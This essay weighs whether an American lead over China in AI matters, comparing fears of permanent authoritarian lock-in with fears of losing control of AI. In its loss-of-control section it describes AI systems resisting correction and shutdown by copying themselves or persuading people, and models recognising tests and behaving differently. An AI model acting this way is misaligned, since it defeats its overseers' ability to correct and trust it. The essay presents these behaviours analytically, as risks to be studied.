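# Does it matter whether the United States or China leads in AI? The case for and against prioritising an American lead

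## What the question is and who disagrees about it

Nearly all the companies trying to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are American or Chinese. The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, by six to nine months according to the China analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models) as China. Many officials in both American parties, and many people who run AI companies, think keeping this lead matters more than almost anything else in AI policy. Their opponents think AI that nobody controls is the worse danger, and that hurrying to beat China makes it more likely. Some people doubt that there is much of a race to win.

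### The two fears

The question goes beyond trade and industrial policy because people expect AI to become much more capable than it is today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. If that process favours whoever starts it first, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of a lead in power to dominate all rivals.

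One fear is that a dictatorship with that advantage could use AI to achieve lock-in, where a political order or set of values becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers to watch and repress everybody else, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. Anthropic is worried about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China.

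The other fear is that people would lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems would act against human wishes in ways people could no longer correct. It would then hardly matter which country had built them. This could happen if alignment fails. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and it can fail in at least two ways. Developers may specify the goal badly. Or they may reward a system for behaving well without learning why it does, since many different goals produce the same good behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour only later.

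These fears suggest opposite policies. The obvious way to keep China from leading is to go faster, but racing leaves less time for alignment. Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would without a close rival.

### How the claim reached Washington

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, dates American fear of losing the AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies quickly took up the theme. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. At a 2018 Senate hearing after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American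 work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

That became a standard argument against regulation. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, lists a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill among the measures the argument has been used against. In an early academic objection, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race carried risks in addition to those of a real race, because it could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely.

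The US government took up the idea in earnest in 2021, when a national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter limits on selling chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls aimed at China. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or model access to another country. The 2022 controls drew partly on the idea that large-scale compute is a strategic choke point. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that this idea was first popularised by people in AI alignment circles, whose main worry had been AI itself.

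ChatGPT came out the next month, and senior officials grew more concerned about AGI. According to Transformer, three beliefs spread together: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate permanently. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top team had come back to China, and that officials basically said nothing else mattered.

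The Trump administration also spoke of winning the AI race, but at first meant something different by it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the cover of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan carries the line "Winning the Race". For Biden's advisers, winning had meant reaching AGI before China, which was a reason to deny China chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took winning to mean that the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Yet by September 2026, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won, almost word for word what Biden's officials had told Axios.

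Congress has been just as united. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

### Whether it matters who is selling the claim

Critics say the industry promoted the race because it was profitable, and there's plenty of evidence for this. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentions China more than 30 times and brings it up in every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training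 data. The defence contractor Palantir also benefited, winning Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, by Transformer's count, while its chief executive was calling for America to dominate AI.

The claim may still be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. Transformer itself grants that some of them are true believers with legitimate concerns.

The companies involved also have different commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants the controls tightened. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House adviser whom WIRED linked to the original controls, testified to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf in December 2025. He said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could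 let the CCP close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Both companies say they want America to win. What each company sells is a good guide to which policy it will recommend, but it isn't evidence that the policy would work.

The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded two think tanks that helped shape Biden's approach, and it once granted OpenAI $30 million. Much of the critical literature comes from a small circle around Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the research behind Transformer's article.

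A speaker's motive should matter most when a claim rests on their word, as Altman's did in 2017, and much less when anyone can check the chip figures or read the Chinese plans.

### What would have to be true

"America must beat China in AI" sounds like one claim. It packs in several, and a person can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Would a lead in AI give its holder lasting power?
2. Would Chinese control of the most powerful AI be much worse than American control?
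3. How likely is loss of control?
4. Does racing make loss of control more likely?
5. Can policy change who leads?

Whether power would last depends on the kind of lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Anthropic accepts part of this. It treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate areas of competition, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it also thinks that an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any advantage soon.

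The comparison between Chinese and American control has to be between two actual governments. It is easy to show that a CCP with superintelligence would be frightening, but whether it would be much worse than American control also depends on what an American president or company would do with the same power.

Reasonable estimates of how likely loss of control is vary widely. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

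The two camps largely agree that racing adds to that risk. Anthropic writes that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate, and Rendall and colleagues fear the same race to the bottom. They disagree about how to prevent it. Anthropic wants an American lead so large that no rival is close, whereas Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking the race at all. Anthropic's approach works only if the leading country would use its lead to proceed more cautiously, and only if the other country would accept staying behind.

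People tend to skip the question of whether policy can change the size of the American lead, but they shouldn't, because the rest of the argument depends on it. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and related measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But if China would stay about as close whatever the United States did, there would be little point in sacrificing safety or diplomacy for the lead, however terrible a Chinese victory might be.

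Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how bad each outcome would be. To use invented numbers, suppose racing made a Chinese-dominated future five percentage points less likely and loss of control two points more likely. Racing would then be the better bet unless loss of control were more than two and a half times as bad. Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction may well think it is, but someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction will not.

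### Four positions

Almost everyone in this debate says they want some competition and some cooperation. Gina Raimondo, who ran Biden's Commerce Department, argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America should outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. The main disagreements are about which aim should give way when the two conflict.

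US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to secure America's lead first. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He argued that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead, so America had to stay ahead, according to 凤凰网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the speech whose headline accuses him of talking nonsense. By November Bessent was describing a dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence", which covers how to test advanced models and how to communicate about serious incidents. But a lead helps safety only if the country ahead eventually uses it to slow down, and according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue contains no commitment to do so.

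Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would use the lead to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he agrees with Bessent about China and, as Bauschard stresses, would have democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows. Export controls are a way to extend that lead and so allow more slowing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

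Both sides criticise Amodei. Leavy makes the complaint of those who put the race first in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that binds everybody tends to favour the leader. Bauschard raises a more fundamental objection, asking why advanced AI that may escape human control should be assumed to stay obedient to Beijing. Amodei answers that Chinese projects would either run the alignment risks or, if they escaped those, be able to dominate democracies by force. This covers both cases but doesn't establish how likely military domination is.

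Matthew Rendall and his co-authors favour coordination over racing. At most one side can win a race, they argue, and it might not be the United States. The race could also start a war, since a state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may strike while it still can. And it could end with humans losing control altogether. They want Washington to put safety first, both alone and together with others, and they add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That last point matters a lot, because restraint carries little risk if a rival isn't racing, but if it is, each side would need some way to check that the other had slowed.

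Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that there is a decisive race. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing toward AGI. Its plans aimed at spreading AI through the economy, most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their account, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as the excuse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries compete in AI as they do elsewhere. But Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a sprint toward permanent dominance a "dangerous fiction", and he fears that it could be self-fulfilling. If American haste ever persuades Beijing to start racing, his argument that China isn't racing will no longer apply.

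## The argument that a Chinese lead could make authoritarian rule permanent

People who put the race first often think that a Chinese victory could never be undone. The worst dictatorships of the last century fell or softened within a few decades, and people rebuilt afterwards. If one of them had ruled the whole world with no prospect of falling, that would have been a far greater disaster, perhaps nearly as bad as extinction. Preventing something like that would justify large risks. The argument that a Chinese lead in AI could bring it about has five steps:

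1. The country with the best AI models gets ahead in weapons, hacking and scientific research.
2. Those gains add up to a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The CCP uses that advantage against other countries as well as at home.
4. AI takes over from the soldiers, police and informers whom dictatorships need today.
5. Since nobody inside or outside can overthrow it, the regime lasts indefinitely.

### Who makes the argument

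Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a country's technology would advance by at least ten years every year, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

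Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar view by political reasoning in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He was hopeful about what AI would do for health and poverty but saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. If anything, he expected it to help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and get clearly ahead. It would then use military superiority to threaten rivals and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand for good.

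By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more worried. The essay describes four AI tools an autocracy could use. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat armies abroad and follow every citizen at home. Surveillance systems could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. AI companions that people had used for years could persuade many of them to adopt any ideology. An AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how best to use the other three. He ranks the CCP as the greatest danger because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies come next, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him because he runs one.

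Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience (which countries stay politically stable while AI upends their economies). Anthropic considers intelligence the most important. The paper then describes two scenarios for 2028.

In the good version, Washington has tightened its controls on chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. China doesn't match an American breakthrough of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese AI companies have few customers beyond a handful of autocracies, and Washington has the leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In the bad version, Washington has loosened its controls or left the gaps in them open. Chinese companies have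 kept up through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities). China adopts AI faster in its economy and army. Its hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries, and its cheap data centres are spreading through poorer countries.

Anthropic introduces the paper with a warning that China could overtake America. But in the paper's bad scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, and China gains by using its slightly worse models more widely and selling them for less. No country conquers the world, and nothing in the scenario looks permanent. A stronger and more threatening China would be bad, but it falls far short of the conclusion of the five-step argument.

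The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. The harshest review, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider evidence against its beliefs about China. This seems unfair to the discussion of chips in Anthropic's paper, which gives plenty of figures. The criticism is fairer when applied to the claim that a lead in AI turns into lasting power, which the paper mostly assumes.

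### What the lead is in

Bauschard's objection that a country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another complicates this argument from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, the models trained with it, and the applications built on those models, which might eventually include manufacturing and weapons. America is far ahead on compute but could still lose on applications. JPMorganChase describes America as betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, and China as betting that wide adoption and AI in physical systems will matter more. Each bet suits the country making it, since, as Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* notes, advanced models draw on American strengths in software, chips and finance, while robots draw on mass manufacturing, where China is stronger.

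Some critics think a lead in models is worth very little. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that first place on benchmarks changes every month and gives no durable advantage, and that what counts in the long run is whose technology other people build on. But first place has mostly passed between American companies, so the turnover is better evidence that a company's lead is short-lived than that a country's is.

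The kind of lead that matters depends on the weapon, and for hacking it is a lead in models. Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within a month the makers of the Firefox browser had used it to fix more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws, which is a concrete reason to want to be a few months ahead.

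Drones are different because somebody has to build them. Anthropic expects a government to put new abilities in targeting or swarm coordination into the field within weeks. That's plausible for software that runs on drones an army already has, but billions of new drones would need factories, batteries and motors, and China is better placed to make those. Bauschard's objection therefore implies that the best model isn't enough to dominate anybody, but it also implies that China would probably get more military use out of a lead in models than America would out of an equal lead, because China could add the models to a larger industrial base.

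Those who think models matter most reply that better models will make today's industrial advantages obsolete. Hyperdimensional argues that a country can spend years fitting current AI into its factories, only to find that the next generation works without that effort. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects superintelligence to design robot factories that multiply rapidly. They may be right about the long run, but ordinary factories would have to build the first robot factories, and a country with a short lead doesn't have time for that.

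### Whether a lead of months could become dominance

Dan Wang estimates that America leads China in AI by six to nine months, and that lead hasn't brought it close to dominance. Aschenbrenner's own figures suggest that a lead of that size might not be enough for dominance even with superintelligence. At his rate of a century of military progress in ten years, six to nine months would equal about five to eight years of technology. That would be a big advantage in a war, but it's well short of the 20 to 30 years in his Gulf War comparison.

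Aschenbrenner replies that progress may be even faster at the crucial moment. If AI went from roughly human level to far above it within months, a country a few months behind would have only human-level systems while its rival had superintelligence. The leading country might then shut down the other side's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with swarms of small drones, without spending years building a new army.

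Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large technological gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries are six months apart and that AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has made five years of progress at the old speed. The follower then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but six months now amounts to five years of technology. The technological gap would keep growing if research kept accelerating, and would shrink if discoveries became harder to make or the follower stole the leader's model.

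So a short lead could become much more valuable without becoming any longer, but the leader would have to use it before the other side caught up. A sceptic published by the Lowy Institute raises this objection, accepting that AI is important but doubting that it will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, the sceptic argues, America may not have a monopoly on the technology, just as it failed to keep one on the atomic bomb. The same applies to China, which would have to secure total victory before America caught up.

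Recursive self-improvement also depends on compute, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that America has ten times as much as China. Amodei worries that an authoritarian country might start the process first and become impossible to catch, but on these figures America is much more likely to do so. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could still win by stealing an American model that automates AI research, then improving it with fewer precautions. He also expected China to build power stations faster than America, because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as America has in total. But theft would only bring China level. To pull ahead with a tenth of the compute, it would have to gain an enormous amount from taking fewer precautions, or get many more chips, which Anthropic wants to prevent.

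A Chinese government that wanted to dominate America would have to deal with American nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome these weapons. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones might secretly sabotage launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Amodei adds that AI could manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through propaganda and surveillance so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate. Even if America's nuclear weapons still worked, they might not deter an attacker who doubted that Washington would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm.

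All of this is possible, but a disarming attack has to be close to perfect, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, so a cautious dictator would need extraordinary faith in untested weapons designed by an AI. Gradual takeover by propaganda wouldn't require disabling the nuclear deterrent, but it would have to work on a population whose government had powerful AI of its own. Amodei grants that the deterrent may hold but says the stakes are too high to count on it. That's a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. It is also a reason to protect submarines and warning systems better, which Amodei recommends in a footnote and America could do whether or not it was ahead in AI.

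The defenders' best reply, which seems right, is Amodei's argument that nobody can counter AI-designed drones, hacking and propaganda without comparably powerful AI.

However, America could defend itself with AI roughly level with China's, or even a few months behind, unless a small lead could grow into a runaway one. The argument that America needs a large lead to avoid conquest therefore depends heavily on how far recursive self-improvement would widen a small lead.

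### Whether the CCP would use it abroad

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in Current Affairs, objects that Amodei confuses being authoritarian with being aggressive. A government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries, and Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. On this view, Washington should ask whether the country that gets powerful AI threatens other countries, whatever its form of government.

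Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the CCP intends, but he points to its mass detention of Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, its threats to take Taiwan by force and its wish for a world order centred on China. Most of that record concerns people the CCP regards as its own subjects. It shows that the Party would use AI for repression and that Taiwan has a great deal to fear, but it is weak evidence of a plan to rule America or Europe. But governments plan partly around what they are able to do, and no government has ever had the kind of power Aschenbrenner describes, so it is uncertain what either a Chinese or an American government would do with it.

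A regime that cared only about its own survival might also have a reason to act abroad, because it would have to fear that free countries could inspire its citizens or future leaders to want a different political system. This fear is central to the best-known account of why totalitarian governments end.

### How a regime could last indefinitely

The economist Bryan Caplan gave that account in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which he previewed on Econlib (2005). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether totalitarian rule is short by nature or the world has been lucky, and decided that a lot depends on succession, because the founders were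 ruthless but their successors often weren't.

Caplan thought that totalitarian governments face a dilemma. To keep future leaders loyal, they should shut out the rest of the world, but while freer countries exist, doing so makes them fall behind. To keep up, they have to expose future leaders to outside influences that weaken their faith in the system. He concluded that the dangers to watch for were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

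Powerful AI might help an authoritarian government keep power. If AI did its research, the state could perhaps close itself off without falling behind. Obedient machines could also replace people who might refuse orders. Aschenbrenner imagines robot soldiers and police built to obey one leader perfectly, which would leave no one to stage a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd.

The leader would still die eventually, but *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could preserve a regime's goals after its founders were gone. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors interpret the old rules differently, but computers can store an AI system exactly and indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how rulers could use this. They would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand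 it and want to enforce it, and give that AGI the power to do so. They would keep copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check that the AGI in charge hadn't changed.

Copies protect against errors because a majority of them is unlikely to go wrong in the same period. If each of three copies had a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the errors were independent, two or more would fail together about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, a majority would fail about 0.001% of the time. The intact copies could then repair the damaged ones. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate, intelligent action could interrupt such an institution. An AGI that controlled the army and police could put down a revolt, which leaves powerful outsiders as the main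 threat. World domination matters so much to the argument because it would remove that threat, and would also leave no free country for the regime's people to compare it with.

The engineering seems sound, but it depends on some large assumptions, including that alignment works. Copying an AGI preserves whatever goals it has, so if the developers got those goals slightly wrong, every copy would have the same mistake. The CCP would then be among those who lost control of the AGI.

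The rulers would also have to be willing to agree on one set of goals and give AI the power to enforce them, probably losing the ability to change their minds. Dictators tend to guard that ability, and rival factions would each want to choose the goals. Until the handover, a few people would control the AI, and anyone who seized it from them would control the state. Replacing millions of enforcers with AI might therefore prevent popular revolts but make palace coups more tempting. It is more plausible that AI would keep the Party in power for a very long time than that the Party would fix its goals forever.

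People who have studied permanent totalitarianism don't generally think it's likely. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges the most extreme outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome hard technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. The Forethought article doesn't express much confidence that events of this kind will happen, but considers them likely enough to be worth working on. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government arising within a thousand years and then lasting a thousand or more. That may be too low because it predates modern AI, but it also covers every government over ten centuries. The chance that the CCP does this because of a lead in AI over the next few years must be a good deal smaller than the chance that anyone ever does.

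The defenders' strongest argument is that even a small chance of something permanent can matter a lot. But the same reasoning applies to other small chances of permanent disaster. Caplan himself worried that a world government set up to handle global risks might lead to totalitarianism, which he considered the worse danger. That worry also applies to a powerful international authority over AI, and to an "eternal 1991", in which permanently dominant democracies would face no outside check if they stopped being democratic.

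### The weaker claim

Someone can doubt that a Chinese lead would bring permanent world domination and still think it would be very bad. Amodei makes this point himself. If several powers each had strong AI and none could defeat the others, the world might split into spheres like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing its own population. This scenario is much more plausible because it requires only that AI makes people easier to watch and control, not that China gains a decisive strategic advantage or wants to conquer America.

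However, an American lead would do much less to prevent this, because a government can repress its citizens without the best model. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, China in 2028 has models about as capable as America's best from 2026 or 2027, and those might well be good enough for surveillance and censorship. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. He hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could limit it, perhaps by giving dissidents information and AI tools that their governments can't block. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, though, he says he is much less confident of such ideas than of AI's benefits for medicine. If he's wrong about them, America could keep its lead without making the Chinese people any freer.

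The lead matters more for countries outside China, because military power is relative. A China with better AI than America's could hack more successfully, put more pressure on Taiwan and sell more surveillance systems to other autocrats. These harms are good reasons to prefer an American lead, but later governments can sometimes reverse them, as America and its allies have reversed bad balances of power before. Someone who fears only a stronger and more repressive China has reason to compete hard, but much less reason to accept an added risk of human extinction in order to win.

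## The argument that losing control of AI is the larger danger

The case for beating China to superintelligence depends on the winner being able to control it. If nobody can reliably control superintelligence, an American one is about as dangerous as a Chinese one, and hurrying to build it first only makes the disaster come sooner. Someone can accept this argument and still share Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the CCP.

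Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that has plenty of resources and can't be switched off, so an AI whose goals differed from its developers' would have a reason to seek power and resist correction. To show that such a system could harm people without hating them, Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill while running a hydroelectric project. A system much cleverer than people could keep them from switching it off by copying itself across the internet or talking someone into leaving it on. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching early versions fail, but that method doesn't work when a single failure is permanent.

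None of this shows that racing is a mistake unless the risk is substantial, extra time would reduce it, and American restraint would not simply leave a less careful developer to build the same systems.

### How racing could lead to loss of control

A developer with a close rival loses part of its lead every week it spends on testing. Good testing is also getting slower because, as Rendall and colleagues note, frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. A rushed test may only show how a model acts when it knows it is in a test. If the developer then releases the model early, people give it access to their computers, money and perhaps weapons before anyone knows how it behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

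Automating AI research may be the most dangerous shortcut. Amodei says that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and he fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. A company with a new model that is very good at AI research could spend three months checking it before letting it work on the next model, but a rival that skipped the check would be three months ahead. If the company skips the check too, a hidden flaw in the first model can affect how it builds the second, and the researchers may by then depend on those same models to look for flaws.

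Racing also makes governments reluctant to impose rules that would slow everybody down equally. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Donald Trump answered the next day that America had to keep its lead over China, and that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. He also called the proposal a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Without common rules, a company that wants to be careful has to accept losing ground to less careful competitors.

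Officials who do believe in the danger might still race. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that people who apply the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" to AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

These routes are all plausible, but China isn't the only reason developers take them. American companies also compete with one another for customers and investors, and would keep doing so if China dropped out. Ending the national race would therefore remove some of the pressure to cut corners, but probably not most of it.

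### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist whose MIT group has worked on AI safety since 2017, made the best-known attack on Amodei's "entente" of democracies in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He called the race to AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. In his view, both sides lose massively as soon as either one builds AGI, because developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

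Tegmark complained that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He added that any company claiming to have a secret plan should want its rivals to have it, because a company that loses the race is much better off if the winner can control its AGI.

Tegmark proposed instead that every country press ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, under national safety standards. Developers of AGI would have to prove with numbers that it was safe, as builders of nuclear reactors do when they show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. He thought that America and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, and could then push other countries to follow.

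In the comments, one reader objected that if "tool AI" means AI that people can control, the proposal amounts to building AI safely, which everyone already wants. Another doubted that even o1-preview, an OpenAI model of the time, could meet a strict numerical standard. If only one country enforced the standard, it might end up banning its own best models. A third reader thought that layers of imperfect safeguards could be good enough without mathematical guarantees. These criticisms are fair. Nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for a system this new, and the lack of a number doesn't show that the risk is high.

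Calling the contest a "suicide race" also assumes that AGI would escape human control, which is the main question. If that were certain, being the first to build it would be no help, and Tegmark says he has never heard a version of the "but China!" argument that makes sense on that assumption. But if the chance of losing control were 10%, the race would be a horrible gamble that a frightened government might still take.

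Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's position and now wants to slow down. He says he didn't want to in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails. If he's right, an extra year would be much more useful now than when Tegmark wrote.

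However, Amodei thinks that developers can keep control. In his November essay, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if it reached that conclusion, so outsiders have good reason to check its reasoning. Amodei is proposing laws that would let them do so, through compulsory testing and independent evaluators working inside the companies.

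### *The Manhattan Trap*

Tegmark's argument relies on pessimism about alignment. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes a more ambitious argument that tries to do without it, and takes no position on how likely loss of control is. The paper assumes, as supporters of a race have to, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

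If the first belief is true, losing control would be as bad as it could be, since an AI that can defeat any army in the world can also defeat the army of the country that built it. Losing control would also be more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because if AI improved gradually, rivals would see the advantage coming and could copy the technology, steal it or attack. During a sudden leap, safety researchers would have very little time, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones. Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on this kind of leap.

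Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers in a race. A rival might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence. If the United States did finish, the few people who controlled the system would have as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an enormous prize and an ordinary risk of accidents. But it doesn't show that racing is self-defeating, because the same leap would also make a Chinese victory much worse. One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports this objection. Suppose the American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, that China has a 20% chance of building it if America holds back, and that Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would build it.

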